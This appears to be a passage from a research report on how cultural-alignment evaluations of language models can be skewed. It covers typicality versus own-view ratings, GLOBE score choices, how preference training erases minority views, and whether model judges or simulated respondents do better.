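The same data revealed a different problem with self-reports. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* (2012), Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (who now counted Hong Kong as part of China) measured how often people chose the ends of the scale. Leaving out the neutral answer 3, they calculated

extreme responding = (number of 1s and 5s) / (number of 1s, 2s, 4s and 5s).

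Everyone rated the same imaginary people, so differences between countries couldn't come from differences in the people they rated. Students in Hong Kong, South Korea, Germany and Japan chose extreme answers least often, while students in Poland, the Chinese city of Changchun, and several African and Southeast Asian samples chose them most often.

Extreme answers raise a country's average whenever most people are on the upper side of the scale. Suppose that in two countries 70% of people consider themselves competent and 30% don't. If everyone in the first country answers 5 or 1, the average is 3.8. If everyone in the second answers 4 or 2, it is 3.4. The first country looks more competent even though people in both see themselves the same way.

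Response style seems to have affected the self-ratings of conscientiousness. Across the samples, these ratings correlated at .70 with extreme responding. Correcting for response style moved Hong Kong up 11 places, South Korea up seven and Japan up three, while Burkina Faso fell six. The correlation between conscientiousness and national income shrank from −.71 to −.33, and the correlation with life expectancy from −.65 to −.26. With 22 samples, neither corrected correlation was statistically significant.

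The correction may have gone too far, because extreme answers were more common in poorer countries. Removing everything that goes with extreme answers could also remove real differences in conscientiousness. But even after the correction, self-ratings didn't rise with wealth as Heine and colleagues expected, so response style is only part of the explanation.

The finding also weakens some of the evidence that national stereotypes are accurate. In the Baltic study, the same people described themselves and a typical compatriot on the scales that Mõttus and colleagues used. A preference for extreme answers would raise both sets of ratings, so it could explain some of the agreement between the two rankings of countries.

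### A choice between two responses

These problems are worst when researchers compare countries' average scores on scales with vague labels. People may answer "How assertive are you?" by comparing themselves with someone less assertive. They have less room to do that with "Would you apply for this promotion if three colleagues wanted it too?" because the situation supplies the standard. In *PLURAL*'s own-view question, the rater picks one of two responses, so a preference for extreme answers can't change which one they pick.

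The reference-group effect is a weak reason to distrust own-view answers when the question is what most Japanese people prefer. If 60% of a representative sample choose "apply", a researcher can say that "apply" is the majority choice without knowing how other countries would answer. The effect would matter if "typical of Japan" meant what distinguishes Japan from other countries.

People might still hide an unpopular preference. In the global gender survey, Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this and found little sign that people had overstated their support for women working. Each topic needs its own check, since people who are frank about jobs may be less frank about religion or sex. Someone who hides a preference in a rating would also hide it in a pairwise comparison, and correcting for scale use would not reveal it.

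### Beliefs about others as part of culture

So far, this report has counted a shared belief about one's country as an error whenever it differs from what people privately value. Wan, Chiu and colleagues (2007) took a different view in *Perceived Cultural Importance and Actual Self-Importance of Values in Cultural Identification*, which distinguished the values people hold themselves from the values they believe are important in their culture. Across five studies, how people identified with their culture was more closely related to the values they believed were important in it than to the values they held themselves.

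These beliefs also guide behaviour. *Culture as Common Sense* (Zou, Tam and colleagues, 2009) re-examined several known cultural differences, such as whether people explain an event by someone's character or the situation. Participants' beliefs about the majority view around them accounted for these differences as much as their personal views did. In the last of four studies, the researchers reminded bicultural participants of one of their cultures, and the participants' judgments followed what they believed to be the consensus in that culture.

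*Intersubjective Culture* (Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues, 2010) calls such shared beliefs *intersubjective perceptions* and argues that cross-cultural research should measure them separately from personal values. On this view, *PLURAL*'s typicality question would be a reasonable way to find out what Indians believe India values. If most people in an office think that others would resent an ambitious colleague, a newcomer has good reason to know this, even if they are all wrong about each other.

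On this view, agreement among raters is also better evidence. The error raters share makes their average a wrong estimate of the actual distribution, but it is part of what researchers want to measure when the target is what people commonly believe. A larger panel then brings the average closer to the target, as long as the panel is representative.

Actual opinion and the perceived norm differ most clearly in the Saudi experiment, where most husbands supported women working but thought that other men didn't. A model that described Saudi opinion as hostile to women working would have matched the perceived norm and helped to explain why some husbands hesitated, but it would have misinformed them about other men's views.

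### What GLOBE asked managers

GLOBE, which supplies the target for *PLURAL*'s automated test, asked managers for both descriptions and opinions. It told them in its questionnaire that there were no right or wrong answers, and Agarwal and colleagues told their raters the same. But a description of what most people value, unlike an opinion, can be wrong.

Some of GLOBE's descriptions, or "as is" items, are easier to check than others. On the assertiveness scale, raters judge whether people in their society are generally assertive, dominant and tough. On the humane orientation scale, they judge whether people are concerned about others, sensitive, friendly, tolerant of mistakes and generous. These items are about the typical person's character, much like those in the National Character Survey. On the in-group collectivism scale, raters instead judge whether ageing parents generally live with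 their children, and whether children generally live with their parents until they marry. A manager can observe this among neighbours, and a researcher can look it up in a census.

The future orientation scale falls in between. For one item, managers judged whether people plan social gatherings at least two weeks ahead or less than an hour ahead, which is observable, but for another they judged whether more people live for the present or for the future. The scale's correlation of .65 with perceived conscientiousness suggests that managers relied partly on the same impressions as the students who described their typical compatriot. This doesn't show that all nine scales have the same problem, and the wording gives us more reason to trust the items about households than those about character.

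In *What Did GLOBE Really Measure?* (2006), Geert Hofstede objected that GLOBE's questionnaire items reflected the researchers' way of thinking, not the managers'. When he reanalysed the country scores for all 18 scales (nine "as is" and nine "should be"), they fell into five groups, the largest of which correlated with national wealth. Javidan, House and colleagues replied that year that they had derived the scales from theory and that managers could report on their societies as informed observers. They also rejected Hofstede's assumption that a society's practices follow from its values, since GLOBE's results often showed the opposite.

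The dispute is partly about what managers meant when they said how things should be. In 2009, the economists Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn suggested that people were reporting what they wanted more of, given what they already had. One "should be" item supports this reading, because managers had to say whether society would be more effectively managed with many more or many fewer women in authority "than there are now". Suppose managers in two countries all think women should hold half of these positions. They will ask for many more women in the country where women hold 10%, but only slightly more in the country where women hold 45%. The second country will then look less egalitarian, although its managers have the same ideal.

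Hofstede's doubt therefore applies mostly to the descriptions, and Maseland and van Hoorn's mostly to the opinions. Researchers who use GLOBE as ground truth have to choose between the two sets of scores.

### Which scores do AI evaluations use?

In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote or generated the 900 open-ended prompts that Agarwal and colleagues later used. *LLM-GLOBE* compares the answers of four American and four Chinese models with GLOBE's scores for the two countries. It calls these scores the human baseline but does not state which set of GLOBE scores it uses.

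Karinshak and colleagues must have used the "should be" scores, because the baseline doesn't fit the "as is" scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline gives China 3.10 for power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. But GLOBE's *Confucian Asia* describes the group of societies that includes China as high on power distance in practice, and the "as is" average for all societies is 5.17. The baseline gives the United States 6.14 for performance orientation, while the "as is" average for English-speaking countries is 4.37.

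Agarwal and colleagues don't name the set either, but the average difference of 0.494 points between their five target countries suggests which one they used. In GLOBE's published scores for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, the average difference is 0.494 for "should be" and about 0.41 for "as is". *PLURAL*'s automated test therefore also measures how closely a model matches managers' opinions about what their society should be like.

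The choice can reverse the target, as GLOBE's assertiveness scores for the three countries with human raters show.

| Country | Assertiveness "as is" | Assertiveness "should be" |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.20 | 2.91 |
| India | 3.73 | 4.76 |
| Japan | 3.59 | 5.56 |

Japanese managers described their society as the least assertive of the three but wanted it to be the most assertive. A model tuned for Japan would presumably come closer to the automated target by applying for the job in the promotion scenario, but a human rater asked what is typical of Japan might well choose holding back.

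### Could the two tests share an error?

*PLURAL*'s automated test used the "should be" scores as its target. For those scores, managers gave opinions rather than describing their compatriots, so a model is unlikely to have done well on both of the paper's tests by matching one national stereotype. In principle, this makes agreement between the two tests more informative than it would be with the "as is" scores.

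They could still agree for reasons unrelated to what most people value. Ideals influence what people consider typical, as Bear and Knobe found for everyday habits, so raters may have partly reported what they thought their society should be like. The human test also depended on the automated one, because Agarwal and colleagues used the automated scores to pick the scenarios. If the automated judge wrongly scored some feature of the writing as a value, that feature would be especially common in the scenarios that raters saw.

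Results for each dimension would help separate these possibilities. If Japanese raters preferred the tuned model on assertiveness because it was more assertive, they would agree with what managers wanted and disagree with how managers described the country. Agarwal and colleagues report the human results only by country, so we can't tell which happened.

The scale is also a problem. For India, tuning reduced the model's average distance from the GLOBE profile from 1.304 points to 0.943. Japan's "should be" profile is only about 0.42 points from India's, so a model that scored exactly like Japanese managers would have come much closer to the Indian target than the model tuned for India did. Most of the remaining distance therefore can't be a failure to tell India from other countries.

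Some of the gap between the two sets of scores probably arises because they measure different things. Managers marked how far they agreed with statements about society, while a language model scored advice by how strongly it favoured one side of a dilemma. Both scales run from 1 to 7, but a 5 on one may not mean the same as a 5 on the other. In the open-ended part of *LLM-GLOBE*, for example, American models scored 6.83 on gender egalitarianism against a human baseline of 5.06. The models may be more egalitarian than American managers, or the scoring model may give a 7 to any advice that treats men and women equally. A reduction in the gap is easier to interpret than the gap that remains, but even a reduction could come from a general shift in how the tested model writes.

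Karinshak and colleagues also had models answer GLOBE's questionnaire directly, but those results deserve more caution. In their example, 1 means "strongly agree" that an organisation stresses order and consistency, so a low number indicates *high* uncertainty avoidance. They write that the numerical answers needed no further scoring. If they didn't reverse such items, some of the large gaps they found would be artefacts. American models averaged 2.35 on performance orientation against a baseline of 6.14, but reversing the scale would raise their score to 5.65. *PLURAL* used only the open-ended prompts, so this problem doesn't affect its results.

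The ratings could also be checked against standards other than GLOBE. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models with questions from Hofstede's work and from the World Values Survey, which asks ordinary residents about their own values. GLOBE's managers are a narrower group, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, and they answered in the 1990s. A young Indian rater may disagree with them because India has changed since then.

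### Matching the standard to the claim

No single standard suits every claim that developers make about a model. The table lists what would count as evidence for some of these claims.

| Claim about the model | What to check it against | Main weakness of that standard |
|---|---|---|
| Most people in the country would agree with its advice | Own-view answers about the same responses, from a representative sample | People may hide unpopular views |
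| It reflects the range of views in the country | The shares of that sample choosing each response | A choice between two responses hides how strongly people feel |
| It knows what people there believe their society values | Typicality ratings from a representative sample | The belief may be false |
| It knows what others would approve of | People's own approval or disapproval of the behaviour | People may approve in a survey and disapprove in practice |
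| It describes how people behave | Records or observation of behaviour | Behaviour may reflect money or law more than values |
| It captures how the country differs from others | Concrete questions asked in the same way in each country | Standards and use of scales may differ |

Typicality ratings are a suitable check for a model that advises a visitor on what colleagues will think normal, but a model that claims to represent what those colleagues want is better checked against a survey of their own views.

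*PLURAL*'s abstract states that evaluators judged the tuned responses "as more representative of their national values". For India and Japan, that accurately reports what the raters thought. The further claim that the responses *are* more representative is about the first or second row of the table. The automated test doesn't establish it, because managers' wishes for their society are not the same as residents' preferences between two pieces of advice. Agarwal and colleagues asked the right question when they had raters choose the response that fitted their own values, but they would need to ask a representative sample.

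## When would these ratings favour a stereotyped model?

To answer a typicality question honestly, a rater has to decide which of two views most people in the country hold. We can work out how often each response should win if raters do exactly that. Call the views A and B. A rater believes that a share q of the country holds A, and picks the response that supports A if q is above one half. Then

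win rate of A = share of raters whose q is above 50%.

The share of people who actually hold A isn't in this formula, so it matters only if it affects what raters believe. It matters directly when raters are asked for their own view. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that if everyone has a fixed view and picks the response that matches it, a response's expected win rate equals the share of the population that prefers it.

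Suppose raters' estimates form a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m and standard deviation s, both in percentage points. The formula becomes

win rate of A = Φ((m − 50)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

### A majority view that loses

In the climate survey, 69% of people worldwide were willing to pay, while the average guess was 43%. If the guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, the response that 69% of people agree with would win only 36% of comparisons, because Φ((43 − 50)/20) = Φ(−0.35) ≈ 0.36.

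The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, but the result is realistic. In Brazil, where 67% were willing to pay and the average guess was also 43%, only 30% of respondents thought that at least half of Brazilians were willing. The majority's response would still lose most comparisons with a different standard deviation, winning 24% of them at 10 points and 43% at 40. More disagreement among raters brings the win rate closer to 50%, but if their guesses follow a bell curve centred below 50%, most raters will always guess too low to favour the majority's response.

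If the guesses don't form a bell curve, the median matters rather than the mean. In Myanmar the average guess was 60%, but only 52% of respondents thought that at least half of their compatriots were willing. High guesses had pulled up the average, so a typicality question would have split respondents almost evenly.

Suppose raters compare two models on many questions like the climate one. The first mirrors the population, supporting A in 69% of its responses and B in the rest. The second always supports B, which raters wrongly think is the typical view. When the models disagree, the second wins 63.7% of the time, and when both support B, each wins half the time. The second model's overall win rate is therefore 0.69 × 0.637 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 59%, so raters would judge it more typical even though it never expresses the majority's view.

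People who underestimate support for climate action may not be relying on a stereotype of their nation, but a stereotype that led to the same false belief would have the same effect on the calculation. In the promotion example, 60 in 100 people would apply. If the stereotype of a harmonious society led raters to estimate 35 in 100 on average, again with a standard deviation of 20, the advice to apply would win 23% of comparisons.

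### A true stereotype that looks too strong

Raters can also be right about which view the majority holds and still give a misleading result. Suppose 60% of people hold A, and raters' estimates of that share are normally distributed with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The average estimate is only slightly too high. But if raters choose the A response whenever their estimate is above 50%, it wins Φ(15/15), or 84%, of comparisons.

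Most of this exaggeration comes from asking raters to choose between two responses. If their mean estimate had been exactly 60%, with the same standard deviation, the A response would still have won 75% of the time. The choice therefore accounts for 15 of the 24 extra points, and the raters' shared error accounts for the other 9. Better-informed raters would increase the exaggeration, because if they all knew that the true figure was 60%, the A response would win every time.

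This matters for training because developers commonly turn win rates into rewards with the *Bradley–Terry model*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how it works. The model gives each response a reward r and assumes that

win rate of A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Solving for the difference in rewards gives

r_A − r_B = ln(win rate / (1 − win rate)).

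A win rate of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, and one of 84% to about 1.7. If 60% of a country's people hold a view, typicality ratings would therefore produce a reward signal four times as strong as their own answers would. In the climate example, own-view answers would give a difference of 0.8 in favour of the majority's response, while typicality ratings would give about 0.6 in favour of the other one. *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that fitting the model to a single pair always gives the higher reward to the response with the most votes. Fitting therefore can't correct the result when most raters are wrong.

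The size of the difference affects how far training moves a model. Under the standard training objective, which rewards a language model for high-scoring responses but penalises it for drifting from its starting point, the best possible result is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(β(r_A − r_B)).

A larger β makes training optimise more strongly for reward. The table shows how often a model would support A after training if it had supported A and B equally often before.

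| Votes used for training | Win rate of A | Supports A after training with β = 1 | With β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views, 60% hold A | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| Typicality ratings in the same country | 84% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Own views, 69% hold A | 69% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| Typicality ratings in the same country | 36% | 36% | 0.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues used a DPO setting that corresponds to a β of 10. However, they trained on survey answers, and a single pass through the data may leave a model well short of the theoretical optimum. Still, the last row shows that training on typicality ratings could make a view that 69% of people hold nearly disappear from the model's answers.

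Raters may not apply the threshold so strictly. Someone who thinks that 52% of people hold A might choose almost at random. If each rater chose A with a probability equal to their own estimate, the win rate would equal the average estimate. In the second example this is 65%, so the exaggeration would shrink to the raters' own error of 5 points, while in the first it is 43%, so the majority view on climate would still lose.

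### Why minority views disappear

Ratings can favour a model that leaves out a minority's view even when every rater is accurate. If every rater knows that the country is split 60/40 in favour of A, a response supporting B never beats one supporting A. A model that always supports A would therefore beat one that mirrors the population by supporting A 60% of the time and B 40%. The two tie when both support A, and the first wins when the second supports B, so the first model's win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 70%. If raters were asked for their own views instead, it would still win, but only by 54% to 46%. Any comparison that picks a single winner has this bias against the less popular view.

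When raters give their own views, the votes at least record the 60/40 split, though developers can still lose it in training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of two responses that 51% and 49% of people prefer. A reward model that perfectly captures this split scores the first slightly higher, so a language model trained only to maximise reward would give the first response every time. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the vote shares as noise.

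How much this loses depends on how divided people are. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 28,763 combinations of a country and a survey question across 131 countries. In 56.8% of them, no more than 60% of respondents gave the same answer. The figure would probably be lower for a choice between two responses, because many of these questions offered more than two answers, which makes a large majority less likely. Wu and colleagues also found that language models told only which country to answer for tended to put too much weight on one answer to the divided questions.

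Researchers have proposed remedies. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* changes the training penalty so that a model gives each response about as often as people prefer it, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method for aligning a model with evaluators' views in proportion to how common they are. But these methods can only preserve the proportions in the votes. Applied to typicality ratings, they would at best reproduce 84/16 in a country split 60/40, and 36/64 in one split 69/31. Protecting minority views therefore requires asking raters for their own views as well as using a better training method.

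### Winning on local detail

Raters can also prefer one response when both express the same values. If both support A, a rater's belief about how many people hold A gives no reason to prefer either one, so the rater has to go by something else. In the family-reunion scenario, raters may have gone by the mention of WhatsApp.

Suppose two models give the same advice in 40% of comparisons, and the one that adds local references wins 80% of these. If they split the remaining comparisons evenly, the model with local references wins 62% overall (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5). It would appear to fit the country's values better, even though both models represent them equally well.

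Language models do sometimes adapt to a country in this way. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, had five models write stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. Many of the topics came from surveys of values, so the stories could differ in more than their setting. The researchers then removed the words most closely associated with each nationality, such as names and places, until a trained classifier could no longer identify a story's intended nationality. Removing 9% to 17% of the vocabulary was enough. The remaining text shared more word sequences across nationalities than the original stories did, which suggests that the models had put local names into a shared plot. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are now old, and newer ones may vary their plots more.

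Training could amplify raters' liking for such details. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models on responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. In one version they changed the cultural substance of a response but kept its cultural labels. In others they removed the labels, changed the language or rephrased the text. The best reward models' scores changed a lot when the substance changed and little otherwise, while weaker models showed the opposite pattern. A weak reward model trained on typicality ratings might therefore learn to reward the word "Indian" more than content that reflects what Indians value. The test used questions of cultural knowledge, but reward models did worst on values in the same benchmark.

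Two features of *PLURAL*'s human evaluation limit this problem. The researchers chose scenarios in which the models' automated scores differed most, so pairs with the same advice should be rare. They also told both models to stay under 100 words, which leaves little room for local detail. But a familiar reference could still sway a rater who thinks the country is about evenly split.

### When the ratings can be trusted

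Typicality ratings identify the majority view when the raters' shared error pushes their estimates away from 50%, or is too small to push them across it. The table shows how often the majority's response would win for different majority sizes and shared errors, again with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Share who hold the view | No shared error | 10 points too low | 26 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
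| 60% | 69% | 50% | 21% |
| 70% | 84% | 69% | 38% |
| 80% | 93% | 84% | 58% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% | 76% |

(The bell curve extends below 0 and above 100, which real estimates can't do, but only the side of 50 affects the result.)

Ratings are fairly reliable when a large majority holds a view. In the gender survey, people greatly underestimated support for women's freedom to work, but actual support was so high that the average guess was still about 70%. Raters in most countries would therefore probably have picked the right response. If only 60% hold a view, a shared underestimate of just 10 points would make the ratings no better than chance.

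A researcher with only the ratings can't tell which cell of the table applies. An 84% win rate could come from a 70% majority that raters judge correctly on average, an 80% majority that they underestimate by 10 points, or the 60% majority in the earlier example, which they slightly overestimated. The win rate depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average estimate from 50%.

Own-view comparisons have a similar limitation. Halpern and colleagues note that with only one comparison per person, we can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split and feels strongly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators have different preferences, votes between pairs of responses aren't enough to determine how those preferences are distributed. But we can still use own-view votes from a representative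 sample to estimate how many people prefer each response.

The table also assumes that raters take "typical" to mean what most people value, and not what distinguishes the country.

### What researchers have observed

The results of both numerical examples depend on an assumption about how raters choose. No published study seems to have tested this assumption directly by asking residents of a country to choose between a response that matches survey answers about values and one that matches a national stereotype. The closest evidence comes from other tasks and is mixed.

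Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked 1,000 online annotators whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different social groups alike, and what the average American would say. They measured how much the answers to each question varied with

1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose option i. The measure is 0 when everyone agrees. Its median was .558 for people's own opinions and .481 for their predictions, so annotators agreed more about the average American than they did about the question itself.

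That is what we would expect if people with different opinions can agree on which opinion the majority holds. But the effect was modest. In the example where 60% of people hold A and the A response wins 84% of comparisons, the measure would fall from .48 to .27. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Lerner and colleagues offered four options and deliberately chose contentious pairs. In the earlier dataset they took the pairs from, the two medians were both .198.

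The difference may be small partly because annotators often predicted that the average American would share their own opinion. They did so 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the demographic group. If *PLURAL*'s raters did the same, their typicality ratings would mostly repeat their own preferences. The win rate would then be less exaggerated than the threshold model predicts, but it would reflect the panel's preferences more than the country's.

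*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) tested stereotypes more directly, using images. Annotators in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia saw real photographs and AI-generated pictures of everyday things, such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts, and judged which regions had similar objects and surroundings. People from a region were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs as representative of it. Outsiders often found stereotyped pictures, such as African scenes with rudimentary infrastructure, more representative than locals did.

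This is mildly encouraging for *PLURAL*, which recruited raters from the countries in question. But locals may lose much of their advantage when the question is about values, because people in Lagos or Nairobi can see their local shopfronts but not how many of their compatriots would put the team before a promotion.

Some people also distrust an obvious stereotype. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants guessed whether a human or an AI had written descriptions of fictional people. Some attributed a description to AI because the character was too stereotypical, such as a man in his twenties who works in IT, builds computers and plays games. They found characters with unusual traits more authentic. An obvious stereotype might therefore put raters off, although someone can find a character unconvincing and still consider him typical.

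Agarwal and colleagues came close to running the missing test. Besides the model trained on survey answers, they trained one for India on dilemmas that language models had written from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic character descriptions. Without survey answers to guide these dilemmas, the language models had to supply the characters' values. With 5,000 training examples each, the survey-based model came 18.1% closer to India's GLOBE profile than the original model did, and the persona-based model came 7.0% closer. The researchers didn't ask Indian raters to compare the two. The persona-based model isn't necessarily more stereotyped, so a cleaner test would use a topic on which researchers already know both what people think and what they believe others think, such as willingness to pay for climate action in India. If raters follow the threshold model, the response that 64% of Indians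 agree with should win only about 20% of comparisons.

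## Would language models make better judges?

A developer who doubts that a few dozen raters know what most Indians value could instead use a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a human rater. Model judges are cheap to run and have learned from far more text about India than any rater has read. Some of that text reports survey results, but much of it repeats common claims about the country, including whatever misleads human raters. A model judge could therefore correct the raters' error or repeat it.

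### Predicting what people get wrong

Powdthavee and Geiger had four models predict what people in 125 countries believe about their compatriots' willingness to pay for climate action. The target was the average guess from the climate survey, not the share of people who would pay. For India, the correct prediction was 36%, although 64% were willing to pay.

The researchers used eight versions of the prompt. The simplest gave only the country's name. Others added facts about the population (age, education and religiosity), the economy, the temperature or the actual share of people willing to pay, and the fullest included all of these. The table shows the average error in percentage points for two versions. It also shows how well the predicted perception gaps matched the real ones with the fullest prompt.

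| Model | Error with country name only | Error with name and actual willingness | Correlation with real gaps, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | .77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | .67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | .60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | .15 |

An error of about 5 points is good, since two regression models trained on the survey's answers for 80% of the countries did no better than Claude on the rest. The correlation of .77 is less impressive, because the prompt already contained the actual willingness, one of the two numbers used to calculate each gap. A model that predicted 43% for every country would also have produced gaps that correlated with the real ones.

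GPT did much worse when given the actual figure, and Gemini slightly worse, because their predictions stayed too close to it. With all the information, they estimated the average gap at about 15 points, roughly half its real size. All four models were also less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access. When Powdthavee and Geiger tested the models on 24 questions about American climate policy, the average error was 3.7 points for Llama, 8.3 for Claude and 17.0 for GPT. Gemini produced no predictions, probably because of a safety filter.

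The survey results were already public, so the models might have remembered them. To check, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time from the full prompt. Removing the share of people actually willing to pay raised Claude's error by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2, while removing anything else made almost no difference to Claude. The researchers also gave the models false figures, saying that only 15% of people were willing to pay where at least half were, and that 75% were willing where fewer than half were. This raised GPT's error by 5.3 points, Gemini's by 3.8 and Llama's by 1.6. Swapping the names or incomes of rich and poor countries changed the errors by less than a point.

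Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models worked from the willingness figure and did not recall the survey. This explanation fits GPT and Gemini better than Claude, whose error rose by only 0.8 points, a rise that could be chance. If Claude had relied on the figure, telling it that 15% of Brazilians would pay, when 67% would, should have increased its error more.

Predicting a misperception on request is also different from holding it. A pollster can know both the share of Indians who would pay and Indians' average guess, and report whichever a client asks for. Researchers can likewise ask models to predict misperceptions. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), for example, tests whether models with personas can reproduce how American Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other.

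A model judge asked what is "more typical of values commonly held in India" could go by what Indians value or by what they believe other Indians value. It matters which one the model uses when the question doesn't specify. Powdthavee and Geiger explicitly asked for beliefs, so we can't tell from their results how a model would answer the unspecified question.

### Simulated respondents

Developers could also have a model play many different residents and count their answers, a method called *silicon sampling*. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) tested this method against the European Social Survey. Wang turned the background information of 685 respondents from each of 30 countries into short descriptions. Two small open models then answered 42 questions while playing each respondent, on topics such as trust, immigration and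 religion. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which Agarwal and colleagues tuned for *PLURAL*.

For each question, Wang correlated the countries' simulated averages with the real ones. When the descriptions gave only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −.03. Adding the country's name raised it to .52. The country's name alone also gave .52, and adding details such as education, income and political views did not consistently improve the correlation.

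The simulation was much worse at telling people in the same country apart. The median correlation between simulated and real answers within a country never exceeded .03, while a simple regression on five background facts reached .21. When Wang repeated one simulation, 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random.

A developer who simulates 1,000 Indian raters with models like these would therefore get one assumption about India, repeated 1,000 times with random noise. Averaging the ratings removes the noise but leaves the assumption, just as averaging a human panel's ratings leaves the error its members share.

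The repetition would distort win rates too. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), simulated respondents mostly gave the most probable answer, often with little or no variation. In a country split 60/40, such a panel could vote almost unanimously for the majority's response. Asking the model directly for the percentage who would give each answer reproduced the real spread of opinion much better. But *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that the percentages a model states can differ from the probabilities it assigns to the answers, even in which answer ranks highest.

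Wang couldn't determine whether the assumption attached to a country's name came from survey results, online discussion or national stereotypes. The assumption was not very accurate. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries ranked countries about as well as the best simulation. It also came much closer to the real averages than the simulation with full descriptions did, with a typical error of .056 compared with .180 on a scale from 0 to 1.

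The wording of the answer scale also mattered. The reference simulation ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, most severely (−.82) on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. For ten of the 11, the numbers ran in the opposite direction to the question, and the prompt didn't label the ends of the scale. Labeling them in words stopped the reversal. A model judge that applies the scale backwards could therefore appear to have a false stereotype.

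### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Larger models also have trouble telling countries apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could predict average ratings in 90 societies, using data from 25,422 people. Participants had given their own judgments of how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, singing and kissing, are in each of ten situations, so the models were predicting people's actual opinions rather than beliefs about those opinions.

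Within a society, the models predicted well which behaviours were more acceptable in which situations, with average correlations between .83 and .87. They were much worse at predicting differences between societies, which they estimated at less than half their measured size. For a given behaviour and situation, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies averaged only .23 to .33. A model judge could therefore do well on questions that people answer similarly everywhere and still be poor at predicting how Japan differs from Brazil.

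GPT-5's average correlation across societies was .62 for kissing but only .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over what is vulgar. Prompting in local languages helped only modestly. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between their ratings when prompted in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

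The participants were not representative of their societies. On average, 70% of a society's sample were students, and the mean age was 28. Many averages were also based on few people, with a median of 54 ratings each. But these limits probably don't explain most of the error. Correcting for random noise raised the correlations only to between .26 and .40, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely helped. In the same survey, national averages for belief in God and two other values correlated at .73 to .85 with results from representative surveys.

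*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of non-Western ones.

### People and models on the same task

A model judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be an improvement, as long as it beats the people it replaces. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had both people and models estimate how groups of Americans, such as Democrats or women, had answered opinion polls and questions about which books they would read. The researchers measured the error with

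½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the actual share of the group that chose answer i and qᵢ is the estimated share. This is the fraction of the group that would have to change its answer to make the estimate correct. People scored .250 and GPT-4, the best model, scored .204, so people misplaced 25% of a group and GPT-4 about 20%.

Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, since people are known to be poor at predicting their political opponents' views, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. They didn't collect human estimates for other countries, because that would have required people who knew each country well. We therefore can't tell from their comparison whether a model would judge what Indians value better than Indian raters would.

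They also found that the models stereotyped. When told to answer as Democrats how likely they were to read a given book, the models chose "very unlikely" 13% of the time on average, while real Democrats chose it 33% of the time. The error shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions. Real survey data can therefore reduce a model's reliance on a stereotype, even if the data are about other questions.

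Models have done especially well on everyday norms in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.5's predictions of average ratings for 555 scenarios were more accurate than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Three other models beat at least 96% of participants. But the participants had given their own opinions rather than predicting the average, so anyone who disagreed with the majority about, for example, singing on a bus counted as inaccurate.

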